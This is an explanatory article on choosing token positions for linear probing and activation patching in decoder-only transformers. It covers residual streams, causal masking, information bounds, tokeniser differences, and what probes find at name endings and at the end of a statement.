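# Choosing Token Positions for Probing and Activation Patching in Decoder-Only Transformers

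## Tokens, layers, probes and patching

A decoder-only transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current chatbots, takes text that a tokeniser has split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. To make each prediction, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token at every layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, use these vectors in two main ways. In probing, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether a vector carries certain information, such as whether a statement is true. In activation patching, they replace a vector with one from a different run and observe the effect on the output. Both methods require choosing a token. A prompt of 300 tokens has 300 candidates at each layer, and the result can depend heavily on the choice.

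### One prompt as a grid

Take the user message "Is Paris in France?" and suppose that the tokeniser makes five tokens of it. A chat model never receives such a message bare. Software first wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame of special markers that separates the user's words from the model's. In a simplified template three tokens follow the question: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that names the assistant as the next speaker, and a newline. (Real templates put markers in front of the message too.) That makes eight positions. In a toy model with three layers, the run looks like this:

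| Layer | 1: Is | 2: Paris | 3: in | 4: France | 5: ? | 6: end of turn | 7: role marker | 8: newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) | h(0,5) | h(0,6) | h(0,7) | h(0,8) |
| 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) | h(1,6) | h(1,7) | h(1,8) |
| 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) | h(2,5) | h(2,6) | h(2,7) | h(2,8) |
| 3 | h(3,1) | h(3,2) | h(3,3) | h(3,4) | h(3,5) | h(3,6) | h(3,7) | h(3,8) |

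Each cell h(l,t) is the vector at layer l and position t. The top row holds the embeddings, the vectors the model first looks up for each token, and the computation runs down the table. Interpretability researchers call each column a residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the columns as parallel processing streams, one at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats each vector in this stream as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far.

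Real grids are much bigger. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) lists 62 layers for Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B, with 5,376 numbers in each vector. Even an eight-token prompt gives 496 vectors, excluding the embedding row, or about 2.7 million numbers.

Position 8, the last token of the prompt, is called the final position. If a researcher builds a thousand questions of this form by swapping the city and the country, "Paris" and "France" are content tokens, because they vary from prompt to prompt. All the other tokens are template tokens, including the ordinary words "Is" and "in". Positions 6 to 8 are also turn-boundary tokens, since they lie between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies these three positions in the templates of Gemma-3 and of Qwen-3,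 a model family from Alibaba. The two templates use different markers, but the positions correspond one to one.

### How a vector gets its contents

Each layer updates a column in two steps. *Weight Patching* (2026) and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) both write the update as plain addition. Leaving out a rescaling of the vectors that the model does along the way, it is:

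a(l,t) = h(l−1,t) + Attention[ h(l−1,1), …, h(l−1,t) ]

h(l,t) = a(l,t) + MLP[ a(l,t) ]

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another.

An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. To update position 8, a head computes a query vector from position 8 and a key vector from each of positions 1 to 8. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, "Paris" might get a weight of 0.7 and "France" 0.2, with the other six tokens sharing the remaining 0.1. The head also computes a value vector from each position, adds these vectors up, scaled by their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position 8.

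The inputs in the first formula stop at t because of the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The mask applies at every layer, so position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. In the example, the column over "Paris" contains the same vectors whether the question continues "in France?" or "in Texas?".

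The column over a token such as "France" often holds information about other tokens too, which is partly why Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding". The stream has plenty of room for this, since a single head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, out of hundreds in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. What one layer adds stays in place unless a later layer removes it. One vector can therefore hold the identity of its own token, something about the subject of the sentence and a prediction of the next word at once.

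At the last layer, the model multiplies h(3,8) by an unembedding matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary (262,208 in Gemma-3-27B). Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the first token of the answer. The same calculation at positions 1 to 7 predicts tokens already in the prompt, so those predictions aren't used to generate the answer. Information computed at "Paris" or "France" can therefore affect the first token of the answer only if attention carries it to position 8, directly or through positions in between.

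### Linear probes

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many labelled prompts, saves the vector at one layer and one position from each run, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

score = w · h(l,t) + b

predicts the label. This is a linear probe, because the score is only a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. For a yes-or-no label the usual choice is logistic regression, which squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function; *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this form. If there are many possible labels, the probe computes one score for each and puts them through a softmax. If the label is a number, it can use the score as it stands. Gilg and colleagues did the last of these when they predicted how much a model favours a given task. They had 6,000 tasks, and used 4,000 to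 fit the probe, 1,000 to tune its regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the last 1,000 to test it.

The separate test set matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a training set of perhaps a thousand examples.

Three scores are common in this literature. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. It needs a baseline, since a probe that always outputs "true" scores 90% on a test set in which 90% of the statements are true. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe can rank examples well and still have poor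 accuracy because its threshold is badly placed. For numerical labels, researchers mostly report Pearson's correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and labels follow a straight line. It does not change if every prediction doubles.

A probe is trained on activations from one cell, meaning one layer and token position. A probe trained at layer 20 on the question mark may or may not work at layer 30 on the newline, so researchers have to test whether it does. A "probe sweep" repeats the same training procedure for many cells and produces a map of scores. Pooling instead combines several positions into one vector or one score.

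### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in a chosen way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In the donor run, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. In the recipient run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the donor run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual. If the patch makes the model more likely to predict "Paris", the donor vector contained information that distinguishes the Louvre from the Colosseum, and that information affected later computation.

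"Leans towards" needs a number. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put it on a scale by comparing three runs: the donor, the recipient left alone, and the recipient with the patch. In the terms used here,

normalised effect = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

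If the logit difference is 3 in the donor run and −1 in the recipient run, and the patch brings it to 2, the effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75. The patch has moved the output three quarters of the way to the donor's. An effect of 0 means the logit difference didn't change, and 1 means it matches the donor's. The effect can also fall outside that range. A patched value of −2 would give −0.25, which means the patch moved the output away from the donor's. The ratio is useless when the donor and recipient have nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero.

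The effect of a patch is measured in logits rather than probabilities because layers add their outputs to the stream, and an addition to the stream is roughly an addition to the logits. Its effect on probabilities is less regular. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. However, a patch that only disrupts the computation, so that the model no longer favours either city, also changes the logit difference, bringing it to 0. With the numbers above, that counts as an effect of 0.25, even though the patch transferred no information about the Louvre. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the logits of the two answers separately. Other studies avoid both scales and report how often the patch flips the model's answer.

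The direction of patching also matters. Researchers often call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Copying a vector from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the original vector is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the embedding of "Nobel" in the corrupted run has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but corrupting only "Nobel" in the clean run destroys the answer. The first position therefore looks irrelevant in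 one experiment and essential in the other, even though both were done correctly. When two positions carry the same information and either is enough, restoring one recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one does not remove it.

Patching can also only locate information that differs between the two prompts. If the donor is "Il Colosseo è dentro", patching locates information about the sentence's language. If the donor is "The Louvre is in", it locates information about the landmark. Most designs also need both prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that position 4 in one corresponds to position 4 in the other. Zhang and Nanda chose their replacement words to keep the token counts equal.

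Steering is a related intervention that adds to the vector instead of replacing it. It changes h(l,t) to h(l,t) + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. The direction may be the difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, as in Ma and Rui, or the weight vector of a probe, as in Gilg and colleagues. Researchers can steer at one position or across a span of tokens.

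### Readable here, used from here

A successful probe means that a linear function of the vector at a position predicts the label, so the information can be read there. A successful patch means that the model's output depends on what is at that position. Much of the disagreement about positions comes from conflating these two findings.

The bottom row of the grid includes a vector that may contain information a probe can recover but that cannot affect the answer. A probe may well recover the country from h(3,4), the last-layer vector over "France", and perhaps also whether the answer is yes. But no attention layer follows, so nothing can carry the vector's contents to position 8, and replacing it with any other vector would not change the answer. A researcher could not tell this from the probe's score alone.

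In higher layers, the architecture alone does not determine whether the model uses the information at a position, so testing this requires an experiment. An attention head may copy information about "France" to the end-of-turn marker, where a probe can easily decode it, even though no later layer uses the copy. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for their own probes. They define one property for positions from which a probe can decode an upcoming word and a stricter one for positions where a patch redirects the output.

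Patching evidence also has a gap, though a smaller one. Replacing a whole vector transfers everything in it that differs between the two runs, so a flipped answer does not by itself show which piece of information caused the change. A model may also respond to a vector inserted somewhere it would not otherwise have read from.

### Landmarks that move between tokenisers

Everything so far has assumed that one can point to "the same position" in two prompts or two models. Prompts vary in length, so researchers usually count from a landmark: the last token of a name, the end of the user's message, a newline. Tokenisers do not always cooperate. Ma and Rui, in their study of how models prepare a rhyme, used lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a newline. Here is how the end of that line comes out:

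| Model family | Two tokens before | One token before | Token with the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | of | fright | comma and newline in one token |
| Llama-3 | of | fright | comma and newline in one token |
| Gemma-3 | fright | comma | newline |

The token before the newline is the rhyme word in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but a comma in Gemma-3. A script that always used that token would run without errors on all three families, but it would compare a word with a punctuation mark. Ma and Rui avoided this by taking the rhyme word one step before the newline token in Qwen3 and Llama-3 and two steps before it in Gemma-3. The newline token also differs slightly between families, since it includes the comma in Qwen3 and Llama-3.

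Chat templates can cause similar confusion. Gemma's template puts one newline directly after the end-of-turn marker and another at the end of the prompt, so "the newline at the turn boundary" could mean either. Gilg and colleagues call the second one "final-prompt", which makes clear which token they used.

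## What the architecture allows each position to carry

Under the causal mask, a later token's vector can depend on more of the prompt, which is the usual argument for probing near the end. But the mask only limits what information a vector can hold, and the model must also have learned to copy that information there. Even a vector that holds a lot of information may be at a layer and position from which none of it can reach the answer.

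### The information ceiling

Suppose a researcher builds four questions like "Is Paris in France?" from two cities, Paris and Rome, and two countries, France and Italy, and uses each question equally often. Let V be the correct answer, yes or no. The mutual information I(V; h) is the number of bits by which knowing the vector h reduces the uncertainty about V, on average. Here there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. Because of the causal mask,

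I(V; h(l,t)) ≤ I(V; x_1, …, x_t)

where x_1 to x_t are the tokens. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory: whatever a model computes from some tokens can't contain more information about V than the tokens do.

The right-hand side is an upper bound that never falls as t grows. It is 0 at "Is" and "Paris", because half of the Paris questions have the answer yes. It rises to 1 bit at "France" and stays there through the question mark and the three turn-boundary tokens. If the target were the city instead of the answer, the bound would be 1 bit from position 2 onwards. So there is no point in looking for the answer before position 4, and the bound is the same at positions 4 to 8.

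A vector can hold far less information than its ceiling allows. At layer 0, the vector at the final newline is just the newline's embedding, so it is identical in all four prompts and holds 0 bits about the answer, although its ceiling is 1 bit.

A linear probe can also fail on a vector that contains all the information needed for the answer. Suppose a vector stores a city in one direction (+1 for Paris, −1 for Rome) and a country in another (+1 for France, −1 for Italy), and the probe must tell whether the city is in the country. The probe computes a·city + b·country + c. The two matching combinations score a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two mismatched ones score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Each set of scores adds up to 2c, so no choice of a, b and c can put both matching scores above both mismatched ones. Without adding any information, an MLP in the next layer can compute whether the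 city and country match and write the result in a separate direction, where a linear probe can easily read it.

### A theorem that later tokens hold more

Prottasha, Kowsher and colleagues (2026), in *Monkey Jump MoE-Style PEFT for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, claim a theorem stronger than the ceiling. The version in the main text is that I(h_t; X) ≤ I(h_{t+1}; X) for every t, at any layer of any causal transformer, where X is the whole input. Monkey Jump is a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and lets each token use only some of them. In one variant, a single vector determines which matrices the whole prompt uses, and the paper uses the theorem to justify taking that vector from the last token.

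The claim that position t + 1 holds at least as much information about the input as position t is false as stated. At layer 0, the vector at "France" or "Italy" holds 1 bit about the input, and the vector at the question mark after it holds none. In a transformer whose attention outputs are all zero, the same gap would remain at every layer. The short proof in the main text shows only that the upper bound for position t + 1 is at least as high as the one for position t, which doesn't imply that position t + 1 actually holds as much information.

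The appendix adds an assumption. Prottasha and colleagues define the information lost at position t as

ε_t = H(x_1, …, x_t) − I(h_t; x_1, …, x_t)

where H is entropy, the total uncertainty in bits. They assume that the loss never grows by more than the new token adds:

ε_{t+1} − ε_t ≤ H(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

Substituting the definition of ε into the left-hand side gives an expression containing H(x_1, …, x_{t+1}) − H(x_1, …, x_t), which equals the right-hand side by the chain rule of entropy. The two cancel, leaving I(h_t; x_1, …, x_t) ≤ I(h_{t+1}; x_1, …, x_{t+1}), which is the conclusion. The assumption therefore restates the theorem, and the proof establishes nothing about hidden vectors beyond what it assumes.

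In the layer-0 example, the first four tokens carry 2 bits (which city and which country). The vector over the country holds 1 of them, so the loss there is 1 bit. The vector over the question mark holds neither, so the loss there is 2 bits. The loss grows by 1 bit even though the question mark, which is the same in every prompt, adds 0 bits. Every template token adds 0 bits, so the assumption requires that the vector over a template token never hold less of this information than the vector over the token before it. The theorem doesn't establish whether this is true, which matters when choosing between "France" and the final newline.

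According to another part of the theorem, the last vector holds at least as much information as the average of all the vectors. This assumes that the earlier vectors add nothing once the last one is known. Prottasha and colleagues say the assumption holds when all attention weights are positive and the model has enough capacity. Softmax weights are always positive, even in the transformer whose attention outputs are zero, so the assumption depends entirely on "enough capacity". In their own probe sweep, pooled vectors did best overall. Without assumptions, the theorem shows only that a longer stretch of tokens contains at least as much information as a shorter one, which is the ceiling again. The theorem also concerns information about the whole input, so a late vector could hold more in total and still hold less about the property being probed.

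### Which vectors can still affect the answer

Take a smaller grid, with three layers and four tokens, and two prompts of four tokens each, a donor and a recipient. With F_l as shorthand for both steps of layer l,

h(l,t) = F_l[ h(l−1,1), …, h(l−1,t) ]

and the answer's logits depend only on h(3,4). Three patching results follow, whatever the model has learned:

1. Patch all four positions after layer 1. Layer 2 now receives the donor's vectors everywhere, so it produces the donor's vectors, and so does layer 3. The logits are the donor's, and the normalised effect is exactly 1. The same goes for any other layer.
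2. Patch only position 4 after layer 3. The effect is again exactly 1.
3. Patch position 1, 2 or 3 after layer 3. As with the last-layer vector over "France" in the chat example, the effect is exactly 0.

Between these fixed points, models can differ. The table below gives the number of routes from each vector to h(3,4). A route advances one layer at a time, either staying in its column or moving to a later one.

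| After layer | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, information at position 2 after layer 1 can move to position 4 in layer 2 and stay there, stay at position 2 and move to position 4 in layer 3, or move to position 3 in layer 2 and then to position 4 in layer 3. The counts don't measure how much information travels along each route. The single route down column 4 is the residual stream, and it may well matter more than ten routes that each depend on a head attending to the right position.

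All three results concern the first token of the answer. To produce a second token, the model adds a column for position 5, which attends to the prompt at every layer. After the first patch above, layer 1 of the new column still draws on the recipient's embeddings. After the second, the patched vector affects the new column only through the token it produced.

Attention also never carries information back to a lower layer. If the model computes something at the "France" position in layer 30, the newline can use it only from layer 31 on. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in sequence. Some models retrieved the first fact too late for the remaining layers to look up the second. Feeding the late vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of those failures.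 So information can be present at a position, and be something every later position could in principle carry, but appear in too late a layer for the model to use it.

In some architectures, non-final positions stop affecting the answer at an earlier layer. One example is Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, one of three open-weight models that You, Jia and colleagues (2026) patched in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*. The last 18 of its 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers instead of computing their own. As You and colleagues point out, this means that the vectors at non-final positions from layer 23 onward (counting from 0) can't affect the answer. That covers the outputs of 19 layers, compared with only the last layer's output in an ordinary 42-layer model. Patching a non-final content token at layer 30 will therefore have no effect on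 the answer, even if a probe can decode information there.

The first of the three results fails in such a model too. If a researcher patches every position after layer 30, the final position has the donor's vector, but the remaining layers still combine it with keys and values that the model computed from the recipient's prompt before the patch. The patch therefore has the same effect as patching the final position alone, and it need not reproduce the donor's output. Anyone who patches all positions to check their code would see an effect other than 1 and might mistake this for a bug.

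### What training puts there

Whether a model uses the routes its architecture provides depends on training. The training loss is a sum of one term per position, each measuring how well the model predicts the next token. The vector at position i affects the loss term at i directly and the terms at later positions through attention. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes these as two roles of one vector, encoding the prediction at its own position and preparing information for later positions.

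*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives early evidence that a vector holds information about more than the next token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, continues with "New York City". Pal and colleagues tried to recover the token after next, "York", from the vector over "in" alone. Their best method patched the vector into a run on an unrelated prompt, made of ten artificial embeddings optimised for this task. It found the right token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, partly because a vector patched in after the last layer can influence only the next token.

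Linear models trained on the same vectors did clearly worse, which Pal and colleagues take as a sign that some of the information is present but cannot be read out linearly. That may be right, but the comparison isn't quite even, because the run with the learned prompt also received the token "New" and could use the rest of GPT-J, while the linear models had only the vector. The test also covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

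*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why training would produce such vectors. On the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best predict a position's own next token happen to be the ones that later positions need. On the "pre-caching" hypothesis, the model also computes features that are of no use at the current position, because gradients from the loss at later positions flow back through attention and reinforce them.

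The two have different consequences for choosing a position. In the example, the role marker always follows the end-of-turn marker, and a newline follows the role marker, so predicting either takes no knowledge of Paris or France. The next token depends on the answer only at position 8. If breadcrumbs were the only explanation, we would therefore expect positions 6 and 7 to hold little or nothing about the question.

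Wu and colleagues tested the hypotheses with "myopic" training, which stops the gradient of each position's loss from reaching the vectors at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training never shapes those positions to help later ones. The gap in loss between a myopic and a normal model measures how much pre-caching helps.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" first tests pre-caching, in which a position computes information for later positions to use, on an artificial task that calls for it. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions; otherwise it is the position's own x. A two-layer transformer does best if every position computes its own sine in layer 1 and later positions collect the sines in layer 2. The correlation between x and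 sin(10x) is below 10^−20, so a linear probe on the input could not find the sine, but a linear probe after layer 1 of the normally trained model did. At p = 0.3, this model reached a loss of 0.0030, compared with 1.03 for a myopic model, whose training prevents losses at later positions from shaping computation at earlier ones. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. Pre-caching appeared even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the sines (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90) are never used.

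Pre-caching had a small effect on ordinary text. A GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit of context (1.93 of 2.05 points) from breadcrumbs alone. In the Pythia family, with models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew. Those runs started from normally trained models and used sequences of only 64 tokens, so they are better evidence for the trend than for its size.

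*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) complicates the choice between the two by proving that the training gradient splits exactly into three parts. One acts through the vector's own next token, and another acts through later tokens, which is pre-caching. The third, called circuit sharing, bypasses the vector altogether. Circuit sharing exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at position 8, training builds the weights that compute it, and those weights also run at position 6.

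They tried this on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet probes recover their state better than chance. For those squares, the direct influence of training was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.69 to 2.74), while pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. Pre-caching and circuit sharing are therefore two reasons why the end-of-turn marker in the chat example might hold information about the question, though whether it does in a particular model has to be tested.

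Rofin and colleagues also found a much larger myopia gap on text than Wu and colleagues had. Their tiny models, trained on children's stories, reached 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 compared with Wu and colleagues' 0.12. The two studies used different data and models, and they also defined "myopic" differently. Wu and colleagues let a later loss term update the weights that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after that step, which makes it harder for the model to learn to attend to earlier positions at all. This difference probably explains some of the extra gap.

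Newer evidence on look-ahead favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features in Gemma 2 and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five further ahead. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions contributed less to those maps than features that served the next token. This result concerns ordinary text and linear maps, and other tasks may require more look-ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through a graph also held substantial information about more distant tokens.

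### Template tokens start from the same vector

The final newline in the chat example has the same embedding in every prompt, so any information a probe finds there about the question must have arrived through attention.

With one attention head, the vector at position 8 after the attention step of layer 1 is

a(1,8) = e + w_1·u_1 + … + w_8·u_8

where e is the embedding of the newline, w_s is the attention weight on position s, and u_s is what the head copies from there. Compare a prompt about Paris with one about Rome. The embedding e cancels. So do the contributions of all the other tokens, which are the same in both prompts, as long as the attention weights don't change. What remains is

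w_2·(u_Paris − u_Rome)

If the head puts a weight of 0.03 on the city, the newline gets 3% of the difference between the two copied vectors. In practice, the attention weights also differ slightly between the prompts, which is another way attention can change the newline's vector. The MLP can then amplify or reshape the difference, but it can't create one where its input is identical. At position 2, the two prompts already differ by the full distance between the embeddings of "Paris" and "Rome" before any layer has run.

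A probe can read a small difference between classes if the spread within each class is also small. At a content token, properties unrelated to the correct answer, such as spelling, frequency or language, vary from word to word and add to that spread. At a template token, much of this variation is gone, since the model starts from the same vector each time and adds only what its attention heads fetch. Suppose that along the best direction for a probe, yes and no questions differ by 2 units at the content token, with a standard deviation of 4 within each group, and by 0.5 units at a template newline, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is about 0.64 at the content token and 0.76 at the newline, even though the difference at the newline is a quarter of the size. If the heads fetch less, so that the difference at the newline is only 0.1 with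 the same standard deviation, the AUROC there drops to about 0.56.

The spread at the newline isn't guaranteed to be lower, either. A head that copies the city's identity to the newline also copies the word-level variation. If the prompts vary in length, the newline's position varies too, and its attention is divided among a different number of tokens.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) gives an example of attention filling such columns. Qwen3-4B was asked to choose between sooner and later rewards, and its activations were plotted at the four tokens between the user's message and the reply. At the end-of-turn marker, activations from prompts that led to a short-term choice overlapped heavily with those from prompts that led to a long-term one. At the last of the four tokens, the word "assistant", the two groups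 were cleanly separated. All four tokens are the same in every prompt, so none of them raises the information ceiling. The positions differ because of what the model had computed and moved to each one by that point.

If the prompt ends in a template token at a fixed position, that token has the same embedding in the donor and the recipient, so patching it before the first layer changes nothing and the effect is 0. Patching it after the last layer gives an effect of 1. The effect at the final position thus rises from 0 to 1 by construction in any model that gives the donor and the recipient different answers, and only the layers at which it rises provide information about the model.

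## What probes find when they are trained position by position

To find out what information a model has moved to each position, researchers usually fit the same kind of probe at several positions and compare the scores. They have done this with names, factual statements, classification tasks and models' preferences, and they don't agree on a best position. Much of the disagreement arises because they probed for different kinds of properties.

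### The last token of a name

Tokenisers often cut a name into pieces that mean little on their own. The tokeniser of Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from 2023, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It makes two tokens of "Hawaii" but four of "hawaii". Under the causal mask, no vector before the last piece can depend on the whole word, so the last piece is usually the first position where a model can represent the name as a unit. (There are exceptions. "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to identify the Eiffel Tower.)

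Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested what the vector over the last token of a multi-token word or phrase contains. The vector over "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, might store both words. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict, from a single vector, the token at that position, the next token, or the token one, two or three places earlier. They used a separate probe for each offset and layer, which comes to 170 per model if the embeddings and the final output count as layers. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of general text.

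Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only those that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b). At the last token of the subject, the probes' accuracy in identifying both that token and the preceding ones dropped sharply in the early layers. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure. It didn't happen at earlier tokens of the subject or elsewhere in the prompts. It did happen at the last tokens of named entities in Wikipedia articles and of 80,606 ordinary words that Llama-2-7b's tokeniser had split.

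The experiment shows that a general linear probe can no longer read the previous token at the end of a name. The term "erasure" suggests more than this, that the information itself is gone. But if the vector over "Wars" identifies the film, it also determines that the previous word was "Star". The probes were trained on tokens of all kinds, so they read the previous token from the direction where it usually lies, and at the end of a name it may lie in a different one. Feucht and colleagues report that imbalances in the training data don't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, but fitting separate probes to the last tokens of names would test whether the information is missing or has moved.

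Feucht and colleagues also used this drop to detect stretches of text that the model may treat as one unit. They scored each stretch by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, with a higher score suggesting a unit. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which only 5% were. The researchers point out that Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, and that its units are often longer phrases such as "gold medalists". In both models, the method missed most of the multi-token words and named entities in the articles, so erasure is a poor guide to any single name even though the effect is clear on average.

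The last token of a name is therefore a sensible place to look for properties of the thing named, such as the country a city belongs to, but a poor place to look for the name's individual tokens beyond the first few layers. The evidence comes from two Llama models, from 2023 and 2024, tested on English text and well-known names.

### The end of a statement

The truth of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." isn't settled until the word "Canada", so no earlier position can encode it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simple statements like this one to look for representations of truth in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

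Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which position to probe. The recipient prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a false statement about Chicago and the words "This statement is:". The donor prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the last statement true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, patches moved the answer towards TRUE at three places: the city, the end of the statement (its last word and the full stop), and the end of the prompt. The city is where the two prompts differ. At the end of the prompt, applying the unembedding matrix directly to the vectors already produces words such as "True". Marks and Tegmark therefore expected a representation of truth at the end of the statement, and they used the layer 15 vector over the full stop for the rest of their work on this model.

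They also explain why they preferred the full stop to the last word. They plotted the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At the full stop, true and false statements separated clearly. At the last word, the main directions sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not. Template tokens largely avoid this word-level spread. A trained probe may not do worse on the last word, because it uses the truth labels, which PCA does not, and with enough examples it can learn to ignore the direction that stands for "China". The full stop is the safer choice when there are few examples.

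A second difficulty applies at both tokens. In the statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the text's probability under the 70-billion-parameter model, so a probe could succeed by detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together. Adding "not" reverses the correlation, to −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark used this reversal to examine what the 13-billion-parameter model represents. In early layers, the plain and negated statements separated true from false along opposite directions, as one would expect if the vectors encoded association. The two directions were roughly at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. A probe on the same full stop can therefore pick up association at one layer and something closer to truth at another. To make probes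 less dependent on association, Marks and Tegmark trained some of them on plain and negated statements together.

The result also depended on model size. For statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the 7-billion-parameter model grouped sentences by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true from false along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", while the 70-billion-parameter model used a common direction. Marks and Tegmark also report that the largest model stored summaries over punctuation in a more context-dependent way, so the full stop may be a less reliable position to probe in that model.

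*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for models to track truth at all. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In such text, knowing whether the statements so far are true helps to predict how the next one ends. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned over a longer stretch of training to separate true from false linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues report a matching pattern in pretrained models. However, their toy model can't explain why the information would be stored at the full stop, because with only one layer, no later position can read what attention has written there. The network has to work out truth at the position where it makes the prediction.

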